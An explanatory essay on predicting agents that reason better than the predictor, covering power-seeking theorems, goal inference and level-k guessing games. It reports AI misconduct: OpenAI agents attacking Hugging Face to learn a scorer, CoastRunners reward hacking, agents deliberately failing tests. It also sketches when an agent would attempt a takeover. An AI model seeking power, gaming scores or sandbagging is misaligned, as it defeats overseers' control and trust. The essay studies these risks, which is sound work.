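The three-quarters figure depends on how the predictor divides up the possibilities. If she redescribes room A as 100 rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, 100 of the 103 rooms are now behind the first door. If every ranking is equally likely, about 97% of goals then favour that door, even though the agent probably doesn't care about wallpaper.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this kind of case against the theorem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can only do things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

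Anyone who accepts this result has found an easy way to make agents harmless, so there is much less to worry about. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

Plausibly, being active differs from being switched off in many ways that matter to many goals, whereas counting one sheep differs very little from counting another. But this reply assumes something about what agents are likely to care about, and the theorem was meant to support predictions without such an assumption.

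Tarsney relies on a weaker assumption. He considers an agent with a random goal, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be valued highly, no goal is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one situation offers every prospect that another does and others too, this agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

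Most real choices involve giving up one option to get another. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which one an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose. His proof covers cases with three or more outcomes. With four, for example, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others with 1/6 each. The table shows how well two kinds of agent would do with each option.

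| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The predictor can't tell which option is more likely without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Counting rearrangements doesn't help, because the agent's choice depends only on how many outcomes it likes, not which ones.

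### From most goals to one agent

Even if a predictor could count goals properly, she would still want to know what one particular agent will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although some may be much more likely in practice. AI designers usually try to specify a good goal, but Turner and colleagues add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful ways of seeking power.

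Thorstad thinks we can learn very little about any actual agent from the number of rearrangements. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he would turn out to be a criminal. He thinks the same would be true of a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data.

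Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. In his account, the argument for danger also depends on the premise that developers will find it hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed a harmful tendency. The disagreement is therefore about how reliably training can give an agent the intended goals, and no theorem about goals in general can settle that.

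Thorstad's own evidence on this point comes from GPT-4o, an older language model. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an AI agent will act while pursuing a task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a scorer worked, sought information as a means to another end, in a way nobody had authorised. This is only one incident, and very far from an attempt to take over the world, but it involved real actions.

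Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's goals are random. He asks what an instrumentally rational agent would then do, and finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. In a single decision between two actions, random goals are equally likely to favour either one. But he agrees that in a series of decisions, the agent will tend to keep its choices open. Suppose it can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and so on for many days. It will probably wait on the first day, because all but one of the prizes require waiting.

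This tendency differs from a tendency to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random goals is more likely to play it than not. A predictor who assumed that keeping choices open means staying alive would expect the agent to take the safe option.

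Gallow also accepts that agents often tend to keep their present goals. If an agent changes what it wants, its future choices may no longer serve the goal it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### How far an agent would go

Even if the predictor has established that an agent is more likely to seek resources than to do any other particular thing, the agent may still be unlikely to seek them. Gallow compares this with asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are not at all likely to choose either.

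One tendency he finds is towards actions that leave less to chance. In an illustration with three possible actions, the agent has about a 38% chance of choosing the one with the most certain results, against 33% and 29% for the other two, so predicting that choice would be wrong most of the time.

Thorstad also asks how much an agent will sacrifice to get what it finds useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few seek total control over humanity. Anyone who argues that AI systems will disempower everyone has to show that they will seek that much power.

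Tarsney answers that the prediction becomes stronger as more power is on offer. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an agent that cares only about outcomes, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a 30% chance of achieving its goal if it cooperates with people. If it takes control, its chance is 99%, but if it tries and fails, its chance is zero. Trying is worthwhile if the attempt has more than about a 30% chance of success, since 0.30 / 0.99 ≈ 0.30. If cooperating gave the agent a 90% chance instead, the attempt would need about a 91% chance of success. An agent that can get most of what it wants peacefully therefore has much less reason to take the risk.

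In a world with many powerful agents, perhaps none has a realistic chance of gaining such control, and Tarsney accepts that instrumental convergence may then be little help in predicting what they will do. He also points out that an agent can have power without taking it from anyone else. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza together, and each would go along with whatever the others suggested. Any one of them could then have any pizza they liked. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

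Agents may also dislike power for its own sake, as many people do, so a predictor cannot be certain that they will seek it. But if she knows nothing about an agent's preferences, she has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

A prediction too uncertain to forecast what will happen can still justify precautions if the danger is great enough. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

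### Which resources, and how

These difficulties would arise even for a predictor who could reason as well as the agent. A less rational predictor may also not know what the agent will be able to use. In the nineteenth century, glassmakers used uranium to colour glass yellow or green. Someone living then could have correctly predicted that people in the next century would look for new sources of energy, but would have had no reason to think of uranium as one.

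The predictor may also expect the agent to need a resource that it has found a way to do without. Suppose someone wants the sum of all the whole numbers from one to a million. If the predictor knows only how to add them one at a time, she will expect him to look for a computer or a lot of paper. But he may notice that one plus a million is 1,000,001, that two plus 999,999 is the same, and that there are 500,000 such pairs. He can then multiply and get 500,000,500,000 in his head. The predictor knew his goal, but she wrongly expected him to look for a computer because one would have helped her.

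In chess, extra pieces are useful for almost any plan, so a predictor can usually expect a strong program to keep them. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice was an exception.

People sometimes argue that a superintelligence is especially likely to acquire resources because doing so would require so little sacrifice. Gallow replies that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, which the argument was supposed to leave open. Intelligence may also reduce the need for resources, as it did for the man adding up numbers. Whether a better reasoner will seek more or less of something therefore depends on whether it can find a substitute, and a predictor who doesn't know the reasoner's methods can't easily tell.

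The predictor can be more confident that an agent will want something if physics allows no substitute for it. Any agent that wants to build or move something needs energy, however clever it is. The predictor has less reason to be sure that the agent will want steel, money, or the cooperation of a particular government.

### Recognising means without knowing the end

Arbital gives an example in which people find a giant alien machine and have no idea what it is for. If they see metal pipes, they can guess that the builders wanted something hard enough to keep its shape. If they see superconducting cables, which carry electricity without resistance, they can guess that the machine moves power efficiently. They can then conclude that an intelligent agent built the machine to serve some goal, even if they never find out what the electricity is for.

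Arbital concludes that an observer may be surer of an agent's instrumental strategies than of its goals. The people who found the machine can also predict that if one of the cables breaks while the builders are still using the machine, the builders will probably repair the cable or find another way to carry the power.

This depends on what the observers know. They recognise the cables because human engineers also have to transmit electricity and understand superconductors. Someone from the tenth century might recognise the pipes, but he would probably take the cables for some kind of rope. If the machine also had parts that solved problems no human had thought of yet, modern engineers might likewise mistake the machine's most important part for a decoration and not expect anyone to repair it.

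## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions the predictor cannot follow

People also use the intentional stance to infer what someone wants and believes from what he does. If a man runs across a station towards platform 4, an onlooker who knows the timetable will conclude that he wants to catch the train to Leeds. She can then predict, for instance, that he will look for the next train to Leeds if he misses this one.

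The predictor can't tell which goal an agent's action serves unless she knows which actions would serve each goal. Inferring a goal from an action the agent has already chosen therefore requires the same calculation she can't do when predicting an action from a goal, and she has to repeat it for every goal she considers.

### From an action to a goal

Bayes' rule shows where the calculation comes in:

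P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the predictor thought the goal was before she saw the action. The term before it is a forward prediction of what an agent with that goal would do.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use the term "inverse planning" for inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions, and describe it as running Dennett's assumption of rationality in reverse. They consider it significantly harder than ordinary planning because many different states of mind could explain the same action.

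Real agents don't always choose the best action, so the model assumes only that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action a | goal g) = exp(β·V(a, g)) / Σ exp(β·V(b, g))

Here V(a, g) is the value of action a to an agent with goal g, and the sum covers every available action b. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 1 and one of two actions is worth 2 units more than the other, the agent picks the better one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If β is 3, the probability is about 0.998.

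Baker and colleagues compared this model with people's judgments. In one experiment, they told 16 people that a dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. The participants watched the dot move through simple mazes and, at various points on its path, rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the gap was a shortcut to one of the goals but the dot went round the wall, people rated that goal less likely, as the model predicted.

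The model version that best matched people's ratings in this experiment let the dot change its goal along the way. A version with one fixed goal could explain a detour only as random noise, which requires a low β.

The participants could see the whole maze, so they could work out the shortest route to each goal. The same inference can go badly wrong if the agent knows a better route than the predictor does. Suppose a visitor to a large garden comes to a fork, and a predictor thinks he is equally likely to want the fountain or the gate. On her map, the left path is two minutes slower to the fountain and two minutes quicker to the gate. If β is 1 and each minute saved is worth one unit, she should raise her probability for the gate to 0.88 when he goes left.

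But he knows about a hole in a hedge that makes the left path two minutes quicker to the fountain as well. Someone who knew this would have expected him to go left whichever goal he had, so would still give each goal a probability of 0.5.

If the visitor takes a shortcut like this at three forks, the predictor multiplies her odds on the gate by about 7.4 each time and ends up with odds of over 400 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. She makes the same mistake after a single fork if she sets β to 3 because she knows he is an excellent planner. She is right about his ability, but she combines that belief with her own poor estimates of V.

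In practice, β has to reflect how well the agent's choices match the predictor's estimates. If the agent sees much more than she does, she should set β low even if it never acts at random. A low β protects her from overconfidence, but she learns less from each action. With a β of 0.1, the visitor's first turn would raise her probability for the gate only to 0.55.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea when there is no short list of possible goals. It looks for a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to every state or action. Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines tasks that people can demonstrate but find hard to specify. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes it as a tool for interpreting the reward functions that developers use to train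 language models.

Many versions of inverse reinforcement learning use the exponential formula, so they have the same difficulty with unexplained detours. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that inference that treats mistakes as random can go wrong when an agent repeats its mistakes. Shortcuts the observer doesn't know about have the same effect, because to her they look like repeated mistakes.

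A more realistic model of planning can help an observer infer the goals of weaker agents. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model an agent that plans only part of the way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Their program can infer a goal even from actions that end in failure. But the observer has to run the planning model herself, so it helps less with agents that plan better than she does.

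### When the agent knows everything the predictor knows

In these examples, the predictor knew the agent's beliefs or assumed they matched her own. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that if an agent knows enough, a predictor has little reason to ascribe separate beliefs to it.

Demski imagines that Bob thinks Alice knows everything Bob knows and possibly more. Bob also expects her plan to serve her goals at least as well as the best one he can think of. He doesn't think she is mistaken about anything, so he can only use his own beliefs in place of hers and ask what would be good or bad for her goals. Demski calls this Vingean agency, meaning agency as seen by an observer who understands an agent only through its goals because the agent knows more than the observer does.

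The claim about beliefs follows from a short calculation. Let X be some statement, such as "the cheese is on the left", and let A be Alice's probability for X. Bob doesn't know A, but he trusts her completely, so if he learned that A was 0.9, he would adopt 0.9 as his own probability. In symbols, P(X | A = p) = p. Averaging over all the values that A might have gives

E[A] = P(X)

Bob's expectation of Alice's belief is therefore the same as his own belief.

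Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and Alice is right about it nine times in ten. Before she moves, Bob thinks her probability that it is on the left is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5, which is his own probability.

Alice wants the cheese, and she turns left. She would do this with probability 0.9 if the cheese were on the left and 0.1 if it were on the right, so Bob's probability for the left rises to

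(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

He could say that Alice believes the cheese is on the left, but he can skip this step and conclude that the cheese is probably on the left.

He couldn't conclude this without knowing her goal. If Alice is equally likely to be seeking or avoiding the cheese, she turns left half the time wherever the cheese is, so his probability stays at 0.5. If he is 80% sure she wants it, his probability rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

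Even if he knew nothing about her goal at first, he can infer it once he learns where the cheese is. Suppose he looks and finds it on the left. Since she turned left, his probability that she wants the cheese rises from 0.5 to 0.9. He can infer the location from her goal or her goal from the location, but he needs to know one of them first.

Bob has to ascribe good information to Alice, even though he can't say what she believes until she acts. His own probability is 0.5, but he knows that hers is either 0.9 or 0.1. If she were as uncertain as he is, she would find the cheese only half the time, and he expects her to find it nine times in ten. The equation therefore doesn't mean that he should treat her as if she had his beliefs.

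One reply to Demski is that Alice may lack some of Bob's evidence. Suppose Bob sees someone move the cheese from the left to the right while Alice's back is turned. He expects her to look in the wrong place, and he can't predict this from his own belief about where the cheese is. Demski's argument allows for this, because he describes a spectrum. At one end, Alice knows everything Bob knows and more. At the other, Bob can predict her completely. In between, each knows things the other doesn't, so it helps Bob to track her beliefs separately from his own.

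Most real agents, including very intelligent ones, are probably somewhere in between. A participant in the discussion pointed out that even an arbitrarily intelligent AI would find it hard to infer some things about the world without any outside information. Bob should allow that Alice may have worked out a fact he thinks she hasn't seen, but he needn't assume she has.

Another reply is that Bob may know Alice holds a belief he can't use. Suppose Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity. He knows she believes that time and space are relative, but he has no idea what this means. To predict where a ball will land, he should still use Newton's physics, even though it conflicts with her belief. He might therefore keep a separate list of her beliefs and consult it only on closely related subjects.

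Demski answers that since Bob trusts Alice, he can also believe that time and space are relative. He doesn't need to understand the statement to accept it, and he doesn't need a special rule for predicting her. Similarly, someone watching a car mechanic may expect him to pick up a wrench often, but this isn't a special belief about the mechanic, because the observer also believes that wrenches are often useful for repairing cars.

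Demski is less sure about a case in which Alice covers a whiteboard with unfamiliar mathematics. Bob can't divide it into statements to accept on trust. He might notice that she often writes the letter beta, but he has to store this separately as a fact about her habits. Demski concedes that Bob's best model of Alice here doesn't seem to follow from his own view of what she should do. Bob is then closer to the design stance, like the chess player who knows a program's habits.

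### Mistakes and brilliant moves

In the cheese example, Bob relied heavily on his trust in Alice. His task would be much harder if he had to infer from her behaviour both what she wants and how well she reasons.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't infer an agent's goals from its behaviour alone. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into actions. The planner includes all the agent's skill and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. An observer can therefore ascribe any goal to an agent, as long as she can say that it pursues the goal badly.

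The table applies their main examples to a person who usually wins at chess but sometimes blunders.

| Explanation | What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To win | Looks for good moves and sometimes misses them |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Would make these moves whatever he wanted |
| Greedy | To make exactly these moves | Always does what he most wants at that moment |
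| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly these moves | Always does what he least wants at that moment |
| Reversed | To lose | Treats his goal as if it were the opposite, then chooses like the ordinary player |

All five explanations fit every move he has made and every move he would make in any other position, so watching more games doesn't help.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations are close to the simplest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour and these contain little else. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the ordinary one, because it only adds two minus signs.

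The ordinary explanation probably needs a longer program, since it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, researchers have found that how much people will pay for goods can depend on the last digits of their social security number, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim about program length is a conjecture, and that program lengths depend on the programming language.

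They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonably rational. People must already share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, argues that goal inference is hard even in what he calls the "easy" version of the problem, where the observer has unlimited computing power and data about human behaviour.

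In practice, an observer can easily dismiss some explanations, such as that a player is trying to lose but always chooses badly enough to win. Such a player would need as much skill as a good one, and it is hard to see how anyone would come to be like that. But the observer is relying on an assumption about what kinds of agents exist, which they didn't learn from the moves.

A predictor facing a better reasoner has a harder choice between more plausible explanations. Suppose a man gives up his queen against his daughter, and an onlooker sees no benefit in it. He may have found a brilliant sacrifice, made a mistake or decided to let her win. The onlooker first thinks there is a 5% chance that he wants to lose. She estimates that he would make such a move 20% of the time if he wanted to lose and 1% of the time if he wanted to win. Her probability that he wants to lose then rises to

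(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

A grandmaster standing next to her sees that the sacrifice forces checkmate. A father trying to lose would have avoided it, so the grandmaster becomes almost certain that he wants to win. Both observers reasoned correctly from their own estimates of the same move, but they drew opposite conclusions about his goal.

The onlooker could avoid this by assuming that the player never makes mistakes and wants whatever his moves bring about, but only if that assumption is true. Someone who made the same assumption about KataGo and watched it lose a large ring of stones would have to conclude that it wanted to lose them.

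Even if an agent is perfectly rational, an observer who doesn't know its beliefs can't determine what it wants from its actions alone. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for any deterministic behaviour, there is a goal and a set of beliefs for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. For instance, the agent may believe that acting differently even once would make its goal unreachable. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would be useful for a real agent. Their theory provides no way to judge which explanations are better, which they regard as an important gap.

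### Inferring goals from results

A predictor who can't judge individual moves can look at their outcomes. Yudkowsky expected to reach the airport because he knew his friend was taking him there. A passenger who hasn't been told the destination can infer it if several trips from different parts of the city end at the airport.

A predictor who cannot follow an agent's actions can still infer its goal from the results, because P(result | goal) is often easier to estimate than P(action | goal). If a driver who wants to reach the airport gets there on 19 trips in 20, and a driver with another destination ends up there on 1 trip in 20, each arrival multiplies the odds that the airport is the goal by 19. Two arrivals multiply them by 361. A passenger making this inference has to assume that the driver is competent, but she doesn't have to be a good driver herself.

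The result also has to be one that wouldn't happen anyway. A pinball reaches the bottom of the table whatever path it takes. The driver's arrivals are better evidence of a goal because he has to take different turns from each starting point, and most other turns would have led elsewhere.

Even then, the result might be a side effect of what the agent is trying to do. Every drive to the airport burns petrol, and a passenger who noticed only the fuel gauge might think that burning petrol was the point of the trip. Someone who watched chess without knowing the rules might notice that the winner usually has more pieces left, and conclude that the players are trying to capture as many as possible. That conclusion would predict many moves correctly, but not a queen sacrifice.

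Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. An observer who couldn't see the score might have thought the agent wanted to crash, or that it was trying to win the race and was very bad at it.

A predictor can tell a goal from a side effect by finding a situation in which the agent can have one without the other. If a driver willingly switches to an electric car, he was not trying to burn petrol. But the predictor has to think of both possibilities before she can test them. A better reasoner may have a goal she has no concept of, and she may then mistake a familiar side effect for that goal.

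The predictor also needs to see several completed attempts. If an agent is in the middle of a long project that it has never tried before, its past results may not reveal what the project is for.

### Inferring the goals of AI systems

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate an AI agent's aims from side effects. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI language model, move through grids towards a goal square. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key to open it. The model collected the key and reached the goal every time, so we can't tell from these runs alone whether getting the key was a goal in itself.

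When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the key in only 17%. This is good evidence that it had mostly pursued the key as a means. But 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, so it seems to have had some attraction to keys. The behaviour doesn't show whether this attraction reflected a weak goal in its own right or a mistaken belief that the key might be needed.

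Arghal and colleagues identify two general problems with judging goals by behaviour. An agent may fail because it lacks ability rather than because it has a different goal, and the model they tested made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. A capable agent may also behave as people want, or deliberately fail a test, because this serves some other goal. A predictor who infers goals from results would then be relying on results the agent chose to show her.

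For these reasons, they argue that researchers should also look inside the system. They trained probes, small programs for reading information from a neural network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined probes with inverse reinforcement learning to study the same model. The researchers applied the exponential formula to 3,194 of the model's decisions to infer how much it valued each position. The inferred values predicted 45.2% of its moves in a separate set of decisions. When the model had to move before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its moves, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing one of four directions.

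The observers in this experiment reasoned better than the model, since they could calculate the best move in every position. They still had trouble telling the model's goals from its beliefs and errors. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Someone who saw only the moves would naturally have inferred that it didn't know about the wall.

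After the model had reasoned, the probes identified its exact position only 13.1% of the time, although they were right to within one square 60.8% of the time. Finding information in a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose an action.

Another way to examine a model's reasoning is to interrupt it and make the model choose at once. Okcu and colleagues found that in a typical decision, the move chosen this way stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. An observer could therefore often have learned the move early without understanding the reasons for it, but she would not have learned the model's goal.

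Even an observer who could do all the necessary calculations would face some limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what she could infer from a perfect record of an AI system's choices and their results. The paper initially assumes that she knows what the system wants, that the system chooses optimally given its beliefs, and that it knows the effects of its actions in the setting where she observed it.

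The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Hospitals want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original records, two in five patients already had that blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment A always worked and treatment B worked half the time.

Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths respond at that blood pressure. If the AI believes A would work for all of them and B for none, it expects A to succeed in 100% of patients and B in 20%. If it believes the opposite, it expects 40% for A and 80% for B. Both beliefs fit everything it has done so far, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

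The observer could rule out one choice if more than two-thirds of the original patients had already had the new blood pressure, because A would then be better under any belief that fits the records. But Bellot and colleagues prove that she can't rule out any choice from the AI's past behaviour if the AI knows only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, and not how.

The range widens if the AI has learned to pursue something slightly different from recovery, such as an internal measure of health. In the original example, A's expected advantage over B could be from −40 to +80 percentage points. If the observer knows only that the internal measure counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy, the guaranteed range is −64 to +82 points. If she knows nothing about how the measure relates to recovery, the range is −100 to +100, so she cannot use the AI's record to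 predict which treatment it will prefer.

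## Opponents who reason more steps ahead than the predictor

In most chess positions, the best move doesn't depend on who the opponent is, but in a penalty kick the best choice does. The goalkeeper should dive to the side where the striker will shoot, and she should shoot to the side he leaves open. To predict her, he has to work out what she expects him to do, which may depend on what she thinks he expects of her. He is then using the intentional stance to model her use of it on him, and she may reason more steps ahead than he can.

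### Levels in the guessing game

Economists study such chains with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who gives no thought to the others might pick at random, which comes to 50 on average. Someone who expects this of the others should choose two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. Someone who expects the others to choose 33.3 should choose 22.2, and the next number in the series is 14.8. Economists call the first player level 0, the second level 1 and so on. A player at level k chooses

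50 × (2/3)^k

which approaches 0 as k grows.

If everyone chooses 0, no one can gain by switching to another number. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in this game. Suppose the highest number anyone chose was 30. The average can't be above 30, so the target, which is two-thirds of the average, can't be above 20, and whoever chose 30 would have had a better chance with a lower number. The same argument rules out an equilibrium in which the highest number is anything above 0.

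A level-1 player expects everyone else to choose about 50, so she has no model of another level-1 player, let alone a level-2 player. If it occurs to her that the others may also choose 33.3, she will choose 22.2, which makes her a level-2 player, but she still won't expect anyone else to choose 22.2. However many steps she reasons, the players she can foresee are at least one step behind her.

*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes the cognitive hierarchy model, a variant in which a player expects the others to be at a mixture of lower levels. If she thinks half of them are at level 0 and half at level 1, she expects an average of 41.7 and chooses 27.8. This variant is more realistic, but she still doesn't expect anyone to be at her own level or above.

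### What people choose

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the economist Rosemarie Nagel had 67 people play this game in four groups, with a prize of about $13 per round. In the first round, the average choice was 36.7 and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the choices were close to 33.3 or 22.2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. The best choice would have been about 25, which is nearest to level 2.

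Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The average choice fell, in one group from 39.7 to 16.7. Nagel found that people chose lower numbers mostly because they started from a lower one, not because they learned to reason further. She counted each player's steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50. A player who takes two steps from an average of 30, for example, chooses about 13. Measured this way, the most common depth stayed at two steps.

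A predictor who knows these results can estimate the average in a similar group well, even if she can't follow the reasoning very far. But the results don't show why an individual stopped where he did. Someone who chose 22 may have been unable to reason further, or may have reasoned all the way to 0 and guessed that the others would not.

### Facing someone who reasons further

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, examined how people play against opponents who they think reason more or less deeply than they do. Their 120 subjects, students at a university in Barcelona, played a two-player game in which each player names a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets a bonus of 20 tokens, and if both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent will name 20. The best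 reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best reply to itself.

The researchers grouped some students by subject, into mathematics and sciences or humanities, and others by their scores on a test of logic and strategy puzzles. They told each student which groups the student and the opponent belonged to. The table shows the average number the students chose. "Higher-rated" means the science students and the high scorers, whom the researchers expected the students to regard as the deeper reasoners.

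| Students | Bonus | Against their own group | Against the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated | 20 tokens | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| Lower-rated | 20 tokens | 16.9 | 16.8 |
| Higher-rated | 80 tokens | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| Lower-rated | 80 tokens | 15.6 | 15.6 |

With the smaller bonus, the higher-rated students chose slightly higher numbers against the lower-rated ones, as if expecting them to reason fewer steps ahead, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The lower-rated students did not measurably change their choices against the higher-rated ones. Both groups chose lower numbers when the bonus was larger, so how many steps ahead people reason depends partly on the stakes.

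The lower-rated students also chose lower numbers overall, so the labels are not a good measure of how deeply the students reasoned. Alaoui and Penta use the labels only to change what the students believed about their opponents.

In their theory, a player stops reasoning when the next step seems to take more effort than it is worth. Suppose she can follow three steps and believes that her opponent can follow six. She can imagine him taking at most two steps and naming 18, so she names 17. She would name 17 even if she thought he could follow sixty steps, so she can't use her correct belief that he reasons further than she does.

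This would explain why the lower-rated students didn't adjust to stronger opponents. But they may also have thought their own group reasoned just as well. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others’ Reasoning*, tested this by giving eighty of the students a tutorial. It explained the chain of best replies down to 11, but not how people actually play. The students then played against opponents who had not had the tutorial.

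After the tutorial, lower-rated students facing higher-rated opponents chose numbers 1.92 lower on average than before. The tutorial should have made no difference to a student who had stopped early only because he expected his opponent to stop early, so at least some of them had previously reached their own limit. They also now chose numbers 1.14 lower against higher-rated opponents than against their own group. They apparently thought that the higher-rated students reasoned further, but could not act on this until someone had shown them the further steps.

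The higher-rated students chose lower numbers against their own group, but not measurably lower numbers against the lower-rated students. This suggests that the tutorial did not simply make low numbers seem like the right answer by presenting 11 as the choice of perfectly rational players. If it had, we would expect these students to have chosen lower numbers against every opponent.

### Two meanings of "more rational"

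In the guessing game, 0 is the right answer if all the players are perfectly rational, all of them know this, all of them know that they know it, and so on. But it would have been a poor choice in Nagel's groups, where the target was about 24.5 and a player who chose 0 would have been no closer than one who chose 49. Similarly, 11 was the least profitable number in nearly every version of Alaoui and Penta's experiment, and 17 or 18 was the most profitable. Against an opponent who names 18, a player earns 37 tokens by naming 17 and only 11 by naming 11.

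A player can therefore be more rational than others by being closer to the ideal or by responding better to her actual opponents. In Nagel's groups, the first sense leads to a forecast of 0 and the second to a forecast of about 25. Dennett's definition supports the second sense because it makes the rational action depend on the agent's information. An agent that wants the prize and knows it is playing with ordinary students should choose about 25, however many steps of reasoning it could follow, but it should choose 0 if it knows it is playing with copies of itself.

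Predicting a better reasoner in this game requires knowing who it thinks it is playing against. About half of Alaoui and Penta's students chose 11 when they played others who had also received the tutorial.

In the guessing game Nagel studied, the better reasoner may even be easy to predict if the other players are ordinary people. Its best answer is two-thirds of the average guess, which anyone with her results can estimate. The predictor doesn't have to reason as deeply as the agent can, because finding that answer doesn't take the agent's full depth of reasoning.

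With two players, the lower number always wins. If they choose 40 and 60, for instance, the target is 33.3 and 40 is closer. A player who chooses 0 can't lose, whatever the opponent does. The same answer is therefore consistent with both senses of "more rational". *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses this version to identify people who are good at strategic reasoning, because many people fail to see that 0 is safe.

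### Language models in the guessing game

Language models were probably trained on text about the guessing game, so a model that answers 0 may be repeating the answer from that text instead of working it out. To reduce this problem, *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) disguised the instructions. It had language models play 25 rounds of the two-player version to compare them with the 132 students and 130 professionals with training in game theory from an earlier experiment.

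*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that larger models start with lower numbers, and that beyond a certain size they move towards the equilibrium and away from what people usually choose. These models are closer to the ideal, but they would lose in a group like Nagel's unless they adjusted to the other players.

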